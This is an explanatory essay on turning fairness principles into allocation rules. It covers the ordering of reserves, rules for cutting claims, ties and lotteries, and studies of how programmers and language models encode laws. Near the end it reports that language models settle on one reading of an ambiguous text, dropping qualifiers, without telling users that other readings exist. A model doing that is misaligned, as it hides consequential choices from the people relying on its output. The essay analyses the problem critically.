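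It is debatable whether filling the open places first would have been the true 50-50 compromise. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) argues that a true compromise required this order, because the city used a single lottery for both kinds of place. Dur and colleagues take a similar view and calculate that Boston's system had the effect of reserving 5% to 10% of places and filling them last, "closer to a 10-90 compromise". But supporters of school choice could reply that, if "half" meant a result halfway between what the two camps wanted, filling the open places first would not have delivered it either. For K1, that order would have gone 77% of the way from no priority to full priority, while Boston's system went about 9% of the way.

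The research reached the city during a year-long debate on school choice that included over 70 public meetings. Advocates of neighbourhood schools were upset to learn that their half of the places had done so little. Supporters of choice wanted to keep the existing order or drop the reserve. Superintendent Carol Johnson proposed dropping it because it had not worked as intended and a new plan already limited families to schools fairly close to home. The change took effect with placements in the 2013–14 school year.

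Indian engineering colleges fill the open places first. An applicant from a disadvantaged caste who scores well enough for an open place takes it, which leaves the reserved place for someone who would not otherwise get in. This suits a reserve meant to help people who would lose in open competition. Filling the reserve first makes more sense if the aim is only to guarantee a group a minimum share.

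### Do people notice the order?

*Reversing Reserves* (Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,013 members of an American survey panel. Participants imagined that they belonged to a favoured group of 100 students, competing by lottery with 100 others for 100 school places. Some saw the same problem with work visas. Each person made six choices between a reserve filled first and a reserve filled last, with different numbers of places. The researchers then simulated one of the six chosen policies and paid participants $5 if it admitted them, so it was in their interest to choose the policy that admitted more of their group.

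If the reserve filled last has 40 places, the group gets about 70 places in total. A reserve filled first needs more than 70 places to give the group more than that. Someone who looks only at the size of the reserve will switch to the one filled first once it has more than 40 places, while someone who understands the order will wait until it has more than 70.

Pathak and colleagues varied the sizes of the two reserves and looked for sudden jumps in people's choices. The share choosing the reserve filled first rose by 40 percentage points where the reserves were equal in size, but by only 3 percentage points where switching to it became worthwhile. They infer that 40% of decisions ignored the order in which the reserves were filled and about 3% were fully correct. Someone who ignored the order and chose 45 places filled first over 40 filled last cut their chance of admission from about 70%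 to 50%.

The method assumes that no other way of deciding makes people switch at exactly those two points. It also measures shares of decisions, not of people. The remaining decisions are not evidence of understanding, because some may have been guesses and others may have come from people who knew that the order mattered but underestimated its effect. The researchers' upper limit for this last group is about 20%.

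People with more education and better scores on comprehension questions were more likely to ignore the order. They had understood that a larger reserve is better, which is true but incomplete, and less attentive participants may have missed even that. The experiment doesn't show which order people consider fair, because it paid them to pursue their own group's interest.

### Visas, vaccines and ventilators

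Lawmakers and expert bodies have also left the order undecided. A 2004 reform of the H-1B visa, which the United States grants to skilled foreign workers, reserved some visas for people with advanced degrees but did not specify when to allocate them. Pathak and colleagues report that later changes to the procedure, made for logistical convenience, greatly altered the advantage these applicants had, usually without public debate.

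In October 2020, the US National Academies proposed reserving 10% of COVID-19 vaccines for disadvantaged communities, again without specifying whether to allocate the reserved doses before or after the rest. Suppose a quarter of the people waiting live in such communities and a single lottery ranks everyone. With 100 doses, filling the reserve first gives these communities about 25 doses, the same as with no reserve. Filling it last gives them 32 or 33.

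A 2024 article by Pathak, Sönmez, Ünver and Yenmez extends reserves to ventilators and antiviral drugs, with a separate ranking of patients for each part of the supply. A hospital could, for example, allocate some ventilators by expected survival and keep others for essential workers. It would not have to decide how many points an essential worker's job is worth, but it would still need a policy for essential workers who are also likely to survive.

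### Chile's overlapping reserves

In Chile's school admissions, a student can qualify for two reserves. Schools give priority to disadvantaged students for up to 15% of places, and some academically demanding schools also reserve places for high-performing students, whom they rank differently. The law determines who is eligible for each reserve and how to rank eligible students, but not which reserve a student eligible for both should use.

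*Overlapping Reserves Without a Common Priority* (Doğan, Imamura and Yenmez, 2026) starts from the simplest conflict that separate shares can cause. Suppose a school reserves one place for disadvantaged students and one for high academic performers. Ana qualifies for both places and ranks first for each, Ben qualifies only as a disadvantaged student, and Carla only as a high performer. If Ana takes the disadvantaged place, Carla gets the academic one, but if Ana takes the academic place, Ben gets the disadvantaged one. Both outcomes fill both places and respect both rankings, so those two requirements don't determine whether Ben or Carla gets in.

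A specifier might hope to settle such cases without ranking one reserve above the other. Doğan and colleagues prove that this is impossible for a rule that resolves the simplest conflict in the same way every time, whoever the students are, and meets four other conditions:

- it fills as many reserved places as possible;
- it respects each reserve's ranking;
- removing a rejected student changes nothing;
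- removing an eligibility that a student did not use changes nothing.

Any such rule admits the same students as a rule that always puts one particular reserve first. Whoever specifies a consistent rule is therefore committed to an order, even if none appears in the code. The proof covers a single school with two reserves and no open places, and it doesn't show which order is better.

The researchers also reconstructed nine yearly rounds of Chilean admissions, with about 3.8 million applications, and reproduced every published result. They then ran their own admission method with each reserve first in turn. The order changed the outcome for 1,185 applicants, about 2% of those who had listed a programme with both reserves. Of these, 591 preferred one order and 594 the other, and the two groups were different kinds of students.

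| Affected students | Better off with academic places first | Better off with disadvantaged places first |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible only as disadvantaged | 247 | 57 |
| Eligible only as high performers | 60 | 272 |
| Eligible for both | 205 | 183 |
| Eligible for neither | 79 | 82 |

As in Boston, students with priority for one part of a school's places usually gain when the school fills the other part first, because students who qualify for both parts use up places in the one filled first. This doesn't always hold, because a student who moves to a different school can displace someone else.

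Under the method Chile uses, the order also affects how many reserved places go to the students they are meant for. Over the nine rounds, eligible students could have filled another 285 reserved places, and reversing the order would have raised that shortfall to 962. The new method eliminates the shortfall in either order. This matters less in practice now, because only three programmes have had both reserves since 2023.

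### What agreement on a proportion leaves open

The order can matter even when the program distributes money. Suppose participants agree to split the household fund of 2,000 equally between need and contribution, with a floor of 600 per person. Paying the need half first, in proportion to shortfalls, gives the same payments as the earlier half-and-half rule. The specifier could instead pay the contribution half first, count those payments as income, and use the need half for the shortfalls that remain.

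| Household | Need half first | Contribution half first |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 400 |
| B | 600 | 800 |
| C | 612.50 | 500 |
| D | 387.50 | 300 |

If the contribution half is allocated first, the remaining shortfalls add up to exactly 1,000, so the need half covers them and B no longer falls below its floor. Both versions fit "half for need, half for contribution", and the participants agreed to that split without specifying which version they want.

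An organiser can abuse this discretion. Pathak and colleagues imagine one who wants to look generous to a group without helping it much, and who therefore reserves 30% of the places for the group and fills them first, instead of reserving 5% and filling them last. In the example with 100 places, the 30% reserve would add nobody from the group, while the 5% reserve would add two or three people.

Dur and colleagues argue that a reserve policy is incomplete without its order, and recommend that the specifier disclose the order and let people choose it openly. This is the obvious defence of reserves, but disclosure may not be enough. Many participants in *Reversing Reserves* ignored the order even though they read a full description of both stages before each choice.

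Boston's camps readily took sides once they knew how the order affected admissions. A specifier can give people the same information by running past applications through both orders and publishing how many people from each group would get in. This information may end a compromise, as it did in Boston. Vague wording had prevented a dispute there for over a decade, but only because one side believed it was getting something that it mostly wasn't.

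Wording that shows whether the reserved places are filled first or last also helps. "At least two of the four places go to locals" describes a reserve filled first, while "Two places go to locals who did not win an open place" describes one filled last.

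## What should the rule do when the principles give no answer?

A case is unsettled when the stated principles give no answer or several answers. The program still has to return a result, so the specifier should plan for these cases. The best response depends on why the case is unsettled.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact tie | Two single people have the same income and have paid in the same amount, but the fund has only one place on a training course |
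| Demands exceed the supply | A floor of 700 per person requires 2,300, and the fund holds 2,000 |
| Incomparable claims | One household needs a wheelchair and another is about to lose its home. Participants said both matter but never compared them |
| Missing data | Household C has lost the record of what it paid in |
| A feature nobody asked about | Household A turns out to have large savings |
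| Cyclic judgements | Participants put B before C, C before D, and D before B |

A participant may say "I can't choose" either because two claims are tied or because she can't compare them. The specifier can tell which by making one claim slightly stronger. If the participant now picks that claim, the two were tied. If she still can't choose, she has no common scale for them, and a small difference in points shouldn't decide the case.

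### Cutting claims to fit the fund

At a floor of 700 per person, B is 1,200 short, C is 700 short and D is 400 short. These shortfalls are claims in Moulin's sense, and they total more than the fund. Economists have studied three main ways to cut them. Each uses a number *k*, chosen so that the payments add up to the fund.

- The proportional rule pays everyone the same fraction of their claim, *k* × *xᵢ*.
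- The equal-losses rule takes the same amount off every claim but never goes below zero, so it pays max(0, *xᵢ* − *k*).
- The equal-awards rule pays everyone the same amount but never more than their claim, so it pays min(*xᵢ*, *k*).

| Household | Claim | Proportional (*k* = 0.87) | Equal losses (*k* = 100) | Equal awards (*k* = 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1,200 | 1,043 | 1,100 | 900 |
| C | 700 | 609 | 600 | 700 |
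| D | 400 | 348 | 300 | 400 |

Equal losses favours the largest claim, while equal awards favours the smallest. The gap between their payments widens as money gets scarcer. With a fund of 600, the proportional rule would pay B 313, C 183 and D 104. Equal awards would pay each household 200. Equal losses would pay B 550, C 50 and D nothing, although D has the lowest income per person.

The payments also depend on whether the specifier equalises losses per household or per person. A loss of 100 per household leaves each of B's four members 25 short of the floor and D's only member 100 short. Equalising losses per person leaves everyone about 43 short, and the payments from the fund of 2,000 are then 1,029, 614 and 357.

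Claimants may also try to change the unit to their advantage. Suppose B registers as two households of two people, each with half of B's income and a claim of 600. Under equal awards, B's members would receive 1,067 instead of 900. Under equal losses, they would receive 1,050 instead of 1,100, so households would gain by merging. The proportional rule pays them 1,043 either way, which is an important argument for using it.

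Some rules combine these approaches. The Talmud rule is named after the ancient Jewish text whose examples it reproduces. When the fund is smaller than half the total claims, it shares awards equally, but nobody receives more than half their claim. When the fund is larger, it shares losses equally, but nobody loses more than half their claim. In our example, it gives the same result as equal losses for a fund of 2,000 and equal awards for a fund of 600.

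All these rules require claims that everyone accepts. But people who produce something together may disagree about what each is owed. Gantner and Kerschbamer call this a subjective claims problem (*Fairness and efficiency in a subjective claims problem*, 2016). Whoever specifies the rule then has to settle the claims before reducing them.

### Which cut do people consider fair?

People with nothing at stake mostly favour proportional cuts. Bosmans and Schokkaert (2007), in *Equality preference in the claims problem*, gave 548 students in Belgium and Germany nine problems. In each, three people's claims totalled 6,000 euros, but only 4,500, 3,000 or 1,500 euros was available. About half the students read about owners of a firm that could not pay their agreed salaries, and the others read about pensioners whose government could not afford their pensions.

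Proportional division was the most popular answer to every problem in both versions. It was also the only rule that many students applied consistently. In the firm version, 36% used it for all nine problems, and in the pension version 19% did.

Students preferred more equal divisions when there was less to share, especially for pensions. In one problem, the claims were 500, 2,000 and 3,500, and only 1,500 was available. In the pension version, a proportional cut would have left the poorest pensioner with 125 euros a month, and 32% of students chose a more equal division, compared with 10% in the firm version. Some wrote that they were concerned about a minimum income.

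Respondents also disliked leaving anyone with nothing. In the firm version, with claims of 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500, the equal-losses rule got 31% of the answers when it paid 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000. It got only 5% when there was so little money that it paid 0, 500 and 1,000.

Other experiments also favour the proportional rule. Cappelen, Luttens and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness in bankruptcy situations*, had 109 students earn money by doing tasks such as adding numbers for invented firms. Some firms then went bankrupt, with enough left to pay 35%, 50% or 65% of what they owed. Students who had no claim on a firm decided how to divide its remaining money. The researchers estimate that 85% of them followed the proportional rule, while a minority followed equal losses and almost nobody followed equal awards. Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009), in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*,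 asked 164 students to act as arbitrators, and 90% of them chose the proportional division more often than any other.

People bargaining for themselves reach different results. *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2004) reports an experiment in which pairs of students took a knowledge quiz. The better performer earned a claim to 1,980 of 2,490 points in one version and 1,640 in another. The budget then usually shrank to 2,050 points, and the pair had to negotiate how to divide it.

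| Share for the better performer | Claim of 1,980 | Claim of 1,640 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule | 80% | 66% |
| Average answer from uninvolved students | 75% | 65% |
| Average agreement between bargainers | 59% | 57% |

Bargainers who failed to agree got nothing from the negotiation, which probably helped the person with the weaker claim. If the rule lets claimants negotiate the cuts, payments may therefore be more equal than impartial people would choose.

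In most of these experiments, however, people had earned their claims or received a promise. A household's shortfall is a need, and there is less evidence about needs. Herrero and colleagues consider equal losses a natural rule for needs, and cite a health care survey in which respondents slightly preferred it to the proportional rule. Most of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents wanted two men with different needs to end up with the same benefit, at least when this didn't require too great a sacrifice. That result supports equalising losses per person, because doing so would give everyone in B, C and D the same income per person, about 657.

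With the fund of 2,000, the proportional rule gives nearly the same payments, so the choice hardly matters. The choice matters more when money is very short, so questions about a smaller fund are useful here too.

### Missing facts and features nobody asked about

If a fact is missing, the specifier can calculate the payments for each plausible value of that fact. Suppose the floor is 600 per person and C says it paid in 300 but has no record of this.

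| Household | C paid in 300 | C paid in nothing | Safe to pay now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 229 | 160 |
| B | 840 | 857 | 840 |
| C | 620 | 500 | 500 |
| D | 380 | 414 | 380 |

The fund can pay each household the lower of its two amounts and hold back the other 120 while C looks for proof. If none turns up, someone still has to decide whether to believe C. Counting lost records as zero punishes people for bad record-keeping, which may not be their fault. Using the other households' average instead is more lenient, but it gives anyone who paid less than average a reason to discard their records.

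A feature that nobody asked about is harder to notice, because the program runs without it. If the rule has no input for savings, it treats a household with 50,000 in the bank the same as one with no savings. That may be right, but participants never said so. The specifier can check whether any reasonable treatment of the feature would change a payment. If A has savings but would get 160 under every such treatment, the specifier can postpone the question. But if counting the savings would cut A's payment to zero, it's worth asking participants about savings in general rather than about A.

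Ignoring the feature in the meantime keeps the rule predictable. Officials who can add new considerations whenever they like can also use them against people they dislike. But the specifier should record that the rule ignores savings because nobody has considered them, so that later readers don't think the omission was deliberate.

### Judgements that go in a circle

A group can produce a cycle even when each member is consistent. Suppose nine participants rank three households for a single grant.

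| Participants | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B | C | D |
| 3 | C | D | B |
| 2 | D | B | C |

Household B beats C by 6 votes to 3, C beats D by 7 to 2, and D beats B by 5 to 4. Whichever household gets the grant, a majority would have preferred another.

One way to break the cycle is to ignore the narrowest majority, the 5 to 4 for D over B, which leaves B first, C second and D third. Another is to award 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second, but B and C then tie with 10 points each. The specifier should choose the method before seeing the votes, because someone who has seen them can choose a method that favors the winner they want.

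A single person's answers can also form a cycle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A, perhaps because she compared each pair on a different feature. If she stands by all three answers after seeing them together, no ranking can represent her view, and the specifier should say so rather than quietly drop an answer.

### The case for a lottery

If claimants tie for something that can't be divided, the specifier can draw lots. The philosopher John Broome defends this by arguing that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, where a person has a claim to a good if we owe it to that person. If two people have equal claims to one place on a course, giving it to either of them satisfies one claim completely and the other not at all. Leaving the place empty would treat them equally but help nobody. A lottery gives each of them an equal chance, which Broome regards as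 a partial substitute for the place itself. He accepts that other considerations, such as doing more good, can outweigh fairness.

Critics reply that a chance doesn't satisfy a claim at all, since the loser gets nothing, just as they would if an official had picked the winner. Some of them still support lotteries because, when two claims are equal, only bad reasons for choosing remain, such as favouritism, and a draw excludes them.

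These views can lead to different rules for near-ties. Suppose the fund has one indivisible grant, and two single people have shortfalls of 400 and 390. Broome's argument suggests that the second person should also have a chance, perhaps 49%. If the only purpose of a lottery is to keep out bad reasons, the first person should win, because greater need is a good reason. That conclusion assumes the data are accurate enough to detect a difference of 10.

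A rule that treats small differences as ties needs a precise definition of "small". Suppose it ignores differences below 50, and three people have shortfalls of 400, 370 and 340. The first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third are 60 apart. If the specifier compares everyone with the strongest claim, only the first two people enter the lottery. If the specifier also includes anyone who ties with a person already included, all three do.

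A lottery is less suitable for incomparable claims, because drawing lots between the wheelchair and the threatened home treats the two claims as equal, which participants may deny on reflection. A lottery is still a reasonable last resort if a decision can't wait.

### Alternatives to a lottery

| Method | What it costs | Who has the discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | It ignores any relevant differences that remain, and losers may find it arbitrary | Whoever decides who enters and with what chances |
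| Secondary criterion, such as the earliest application | It may bring in a principle that participants would reject | Whoever picks the criterion |
| Referral to a person | It takes time, and two officials may decide differently | The official, and whoever decides which cases to refer |
| Going back to participants | It delays payments and needs another consultation | The participants, and whoever words the question |
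| Precedent | It can repeat an early mistake many times | Whoever decided the first case, and whoever judges which later cases are similar |

Secondary criteria can look like technical details but have large effects, as with the tie-break that Freedman and colleagues added to a kidney exchange. A criterion that seems neutral can also favour some people. For example, giving priority to the earliest application helps those who hear about the fund first and have time to fill in a form.

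A program can abstain from a case, returning no decision and referring the file to an official. This works well for rare cases with unusual facts, such as the wheelchair case. But if the program refers half its cases, the official's judgment becomes the real allocation rule, and the fund again faces the risks of bribery and caprice that Elster described. Requiring the official to give written reasons limits those risks, and the reasons can serve as precedents.

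Following precedent means treating similar cases alike, but someone must decide which cases are similar. For example, an official may have put a request for a wheelchair ahead of a request to save a threatened home, but the next case might involve a hearing aid or a family with a newborn. Participants could review the precedents once a year, which would take less work than consulting them about every case and would stop one official's decision from becoming permanent policy.

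Participants who are also claimants may answer with their own payments in mind. Removing names and changing identifying details helps, but not if the fund serves four households who all know each other.

### What people mean when they choose a coin flip

Surveys usually make participants pick one of two claimants, so the specifier can't tell how often they would rather not choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups of about 60 people the same 15 choices between kidney patients. One group could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 30% of its answers.

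If people chose the coin only when they would otherwise have picked at random, splitting the coin answers equally between the two patients should give the same result as forcing everyone to choose. But with an equal split, the more popular patient in each pair would have received 77% of the votes on average, compared with 83% in the group that had no coin option. Discarding the coin answers instead raised the figure to 89%.

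Some people have a slight preference when forced to choose, but don't think it should decide who gets the kidney. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, while most of those who could flip a coin did so. Someone who saw only the forced answers would write a rule that penalises one extra drink a week, even though most people wanted a lottery.

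In a larger study, the researchers tested five explanations for indecision. The simplest is that people flip a coin when two patients seem almost equally deserving. If a person gives patient *i* a value of *u(i)*, the model assigns a score to each possible answer:

- choosing patient *i* scores *u(i)* − *u(j)*;
- choosing patient *j* scores *u(j)* − *u(i)*;
- flipping a coin scores λ, a number that is higher for more indecisive people.

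The probability of each answer is proportional to *e* raised to its score. With λ = 1, someone who values patient *i* 0.5 more than patient *j* flips a coin 55% of the time, compared with 27% if the difference is 2.

Each participant answered 40 questions. The researchers fitted the models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. The table shows how often each explanation best predicted the answers of the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, along with a possible response for the specifier.

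| People flip a coin when | Best fit for | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The patients are nearly equal | 27% | Draw lots |
| Both patients are strong candidates | 21% | Draw lots, or look for a way to help both |
| The patients are very different | 10% | Ask for the reason |
| Both patients are weak candidates | 8% | Ask whether either should get the good |
| Neither patient is better in every respect | 0% | Ask how the features trade off |

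For another 28%, a small neural network predicted best, but it doesn't explain why people were indecisive. For the rest, standard models with no special account of indecision fitted best. Twenty answers per person are too few to classify anyone with confidence, but the results suggest that people flip coins for different reasons. A survey that offers a coin flip should therefore include a question about why someone chose it.

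### Language models rarely flip the coin

Whoever writes the rule might use a language model to judge cases the principles don't settle, or to predict what participants would say about them. Dickerson and colleagues compared people's kidney allocation choices with those of nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

The models usually chose the same patient as most people when one was clearly the better candidate, but differed more when features conflicted. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but would choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. When patients differed only in their number of dependents, most people favoured the one with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose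 the one with fewer.

The models hardly ever flipped a coin when they could. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped most often, but still much less than people did. The researchers tried replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording affected some models, but they still rarely chose the option.

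Comparing repeated answers from one model with single answers from many people may seem unfair, since one person might also answer consistently. The researchers reply that an organisation would probably use one model for all its cases, so the model's answers should reflect the range of views in the population. This is a good reason not to let a single model stand in for a group, but it doesn't show that a model is more decisive than a typical individual.

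Dickerson and colleagues then tried to make four smaller open models answer more like people. They used low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained the models on 3,960 decisions, 30 from each of 132 people in the earlier indecision study, and tested them on each person's other ten decisions.

Qwen-3-14B was the most accurate language model after training. Its accuracy rose from 58% to 77% when people had to choose a patient, and from 45% to 66% when they could also flip a coin. A small neural network trained only on the survey did about as well, at 77% and 67%, so the language model was no more accurate on these simple profiles.

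Training also made the models flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Newer models may do better, but matching the overall rate of coin flips wouldn't be enough, because a program that refers 30% of its cases to an official could still decide most of the difficult ones by itself.

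The researchers recommend that systems record when they abstain and let people review those cases. This review will miss cases where a model should have abstained but didn't. To find those, the specifier could have people judge a random sample of the model's confident decisions and let them choose a coin flip as an answer. Ordinary code can detect known causes, such as ties and missing records, and refer those cases without relying on the model to abstain.

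## Would two specifiers write the same rule?

Two people who turn the same text into a program can get very different results, even when the text is short and contains exact numbers. The direct evidence comes from experiments with laws and official policies, which are usually worded more carefully than the public's fairness principles.

### One drive, 52 programs

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to each write a seemingly trivial program that compared a car's speed with the speed limit and issued tickets. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute, and the researchers compiled realistic speed limits to go with them.

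The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They had two weeks and did not collaborate. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that one group had to implement "the letter of the law". Other programmers also received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

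According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, this one drive resulted in anywhere from no tickets to a separate ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

For example, in a hypothetical drive, the limit is 50 miles per hour and the sensor takes a reading every second. The car does 52 for 40 seconds, slows to 50 for two seconds, then does 53 for a minute. Much later, it does 58 for ten seconds.

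| Rule | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One ticket for each reading above the limit | 110 |
| One ticket for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 3 |
| The same, but stretches less than ten seconds apart count as one | 2 |
| One ticket for each stretch more than 5 above the limit | 1 |
| One ticket for each stretch more than 10 above the limit | 0 |

The first three rules follow the letter of the law but differ in what they count as a single offence. A police officer with a speed gun never has to decide this, because the gun takes only a few readings. The last two rules use the tolerance of 5 to 10 miles per hour that most officers allow. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers explained the spread by such choices, including whether to punish every violation or overlook minor ones. There was also a practical reason to allow some tolerance, since the car went over the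 limit on hills even with its cruise control set to it.

The range covers all 52 programs, so part of it may come from differences between the instructions rather than from different readings of the same instruction. It also depends only on the two most extreme programs, so a single unusual one could widen it a lot.

After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would accept it if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

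In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that an automated system forces people to make every judgement about context in advance. A programmer has to anticipate an emergency that a roadside officer could take into account on the spot. They propose that whoever automates one stage of law enforcement should deliberately keep human judgement in another. A relief fund could similarly automate payments and have an official hear appeals.

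### When the law has a right answer

*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested two remedies often suggested for bad legal software, which are to automate only clear laws and to put a lawyer on the team. Fifteen teams had up to five hours to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that advises people on their debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student.

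Bankruptcy cancels many debts, but the excerpt lists exceptions, such as child support and debts from fraud. The excerpt is clear that each debt must be judged separately, and courts agree, so a person can be released from medical bills and still owe child support. It is vague about student loans, which bankruptcy cancels only if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". American courts interpret this phrase in two ways. Most require debtors to prove that they could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have made an honest effort to repay. The others let judges weigh a debtor's finances, expenses and any other relevant circumstances.

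Most of the tools gave incorrect advice and made the law look stricter than it is, even when the team included a legal expert. The participants did not notice the errors.

Some errors came from how the computer scientists read the law. They tended to treat its meaning as evident from its words, and spent a median of 7 minutes on legal research, compared with 31 minutes for the law students. One participant looked up "dependents" and found the definition used in tax law, which differs from the one in bankruptcy law. Several teams concluded that a fraudster could escape all debts by taking out a student loan. Both members of one of these teams thought this seemed wrong but accepted it because the text appeared to mean that.

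Similar mistakes occur outside experiments. Escher and colleagues cite a benefits system in Colorado that asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a term that appears nowhere in the relevant law or guidance.

The teams worked for an afternoon and had little experience with legal software. Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and years to refine a product. A small charity that asks a volunteer to program its fund works under conditions much closer to those of the experiment.

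### Trained coders with shared guidelines

A more encouraging result comes from Italy, where Cristani, Governatori and colleagues had 14 people translate seven legal texts into a formal language for obligations, permissions and exceptions (*Explainability by design*, 2025). The participants had first attended a workshop, received written guidelines and translated a practice text correctly. After translating the seven texts, they exchanged their work, listened to corrections and revised it.

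The researchers then ran the coded laws on short descriptions of cases. On average, 6% of the cases were coded wrongly, and most of the errors were quick to fix. Cristani and colleagues conclude that "legal coding is a reliable process".

This is an error rate. It doesn't measure how often two coders wrote the same rule, because two different rules can both give the expected result in a handful of cases. The researchers also picked the coders for their ability and let them correct each other. The researchers concede that the error rate would go up if different people coded the laws and the cases. No group worked without the guidelines, so the experiment can't show how much the guidelines helped.

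Even here, one case produced contradictory conclusions. Mario poisons his brother Alberto after years of abuse. Italian law punishes homicide with at least 21 years in prison, and with life if the killer used poison or planned the crime. One coding led to life in prison, but one of the people judging the case thought the abuse amounted to provocation, which reduces the punishment and might offset the use of poison, though probably not the planning. The guidelines covered how to translate sentences into formal rules but did not settle whether years of abuse count as provocation.

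By contrast, the coders all agreed that a woman had made a purchase when she bought a set of knives on condition that she could test them first. This case was routine, whereas the one they disagreed on called for a moral judgement.

### From laws to fairness principles

These experiments didn't involve programming a lay fairness principle, so their figures shouldn't be applied directly here. The speed-limit programmers had to choose between the written law and a familiar custom of lenient policing, but a new relief fund has no such custom. A specifier may also be able to ask the participants what they meant.

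In other respects, fairness principles should produce more disagreement than laws. The word "enough" doesn't specify an amount the way a speed limit does. Courts gradually narrow the meaning of vague laws, as they did with "undue hardship", but nobody does this for a sentence from a consultation. The two standards for undue hardship also show how differently people can interpret need. If household C had a bad month and expects its income to recover, it would fail the first standard because its hardship is unlikely to last, but it might qualify under the second.

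Small words such as "and" can cause as much disagreement between specifiers as vague ones. Suppose participants say that "those in need and those who paid in at least 200 should come first". With a floor of 600 per person, households B, C and D are in need, and A, C and D have paid in at least 200. If a household must meet both conditions, C and D come first. If either condition is enough, all four households come first, so none has priority.

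Escher and colleagues could say that a tool was wrong because courts agree on how to apply the clear part of the law. But two specifiers can encode a fairness principle in different programs that are both defensible, so their disagreement doesn't prove that either made a mistake. The disagreement may also not harm some claimants, just as the choice between floor-first and half-and-half didn't harm households C and D.

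### Language models as specifiers

A language model can write a rule in seconds, which makes it attractive as a specifier. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) built a program that uses models to turn policy documents into rules that a computer can check. They applied it to part of the European Union's AI Act, an American framework for managing AI risks, American rules on medical privacy, and Microsoft's standard for responsible AI. The program finds passages that contain a duty or prohibition, then records who must act, what they must do, the harm the rule is meant to prevent, and any conditions and exceptions. Processing all four documents cost about $20. Experienced people need 5 to 8 minutes for each rule.

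For comparison, two people independently coded each passage, and a senior reviewer resolved their disagreements. The table shows how closely the two agreed before the review, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Does the passage contain a rule? | 0.83 |
| Could someone test whether people follow it? | 0.76 |
| Which harm does it address? | 0.64 |
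| Who has to follow it? | 0.63 |

The coders had practised on 30 passages, and the researchers kept checking their work using passages that already had agreed answers. The coders still agreed much more on where the rules were than on whom the rules applied to.

The model showed the same pattern. Its score for finding the passages ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 across the documents, where 1 means finding every passage and adding no wrong ones. Its rules matched the content of the human version much less closely, with an average similarity of 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. This similarity score can't be compared with the agreement figures in the table, and it is rough because another language model calculated much of it. Still, it gives little support to the researchers' claim that the rules "closely match strong human baselines".

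The program often softened or dropped qualifiers, and it blurred the differences between "may", "should" and "shall". It also merged rules it classified as duplicates. One article of the AI Act requires companies to verify, before using sensitive personal data to detect bias, that other data would not be enough. It also requires them to record why the sensitive data were necessary. Datla and colleagues treat these as a single duty. Someone else could reasonably keep them separate, because a company might do the check without recording the reasons.

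### Choosing a reading without mentioning the others

Critics argued in 2026 that language models collapse ambiguity by settling on one reading of an open text without telling the user there were others. A dropped qualifier is a small example. In the household fund, a model might turn "everyone should have enough" into a floor of 600 per person and return tidy code that pays B 840. The charity could not tell from that code that adjusting the same floor by the square root of household size would pay B 155.

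Human programmers also make unstated decisions, and the 52 programs contained many about what counts as an offence. But the researchers could see those decisions as soon as they compared the programs, because the programmers had made different ones. If many charities ask the same model to write their rules, the model may make the same unstated choice for all of them, and people could easily mistake the agreement between the rules for evidence that the text has only one meaning.

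A specifier can reduce the problem by asking the model to list the possible readings before it writes any code. The list may be incomplete, but people can check it.

### Measuring what annotators do with their discretion

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) offers a more precise way to describe such choices. It concerns annotators, the people or models who use several principles to judge which of two AI responses is better. The first step is to work out which response each principle favours on its own. The annotator has no discretion if the principles agree, but does if they conflict or if none of them favours either response.

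This leads to three questions. How often do the principles conflict or give no guidance? When they agree, how often does the annotator go against them? When they conflict, which principle do people follow, and do models follow the same one?

The same questions apply to a fund. Suppose a panel of participants and a language model each judge 100 pairs of households, deciding which household in each pair should be helped first. The two principles are need and contribution, and the numbers are invented.

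| Situation | Pairs | Panel | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principles agree | 40 | Goes against them in 4 (10%) | Goes against them in 2 (5%) |
| The principles conflict | 45 | Sides with need in 30 (67%) | Sides with need in 18 (40%) |
| Neither principle favours a household | 15 | Free choice | Free choice |

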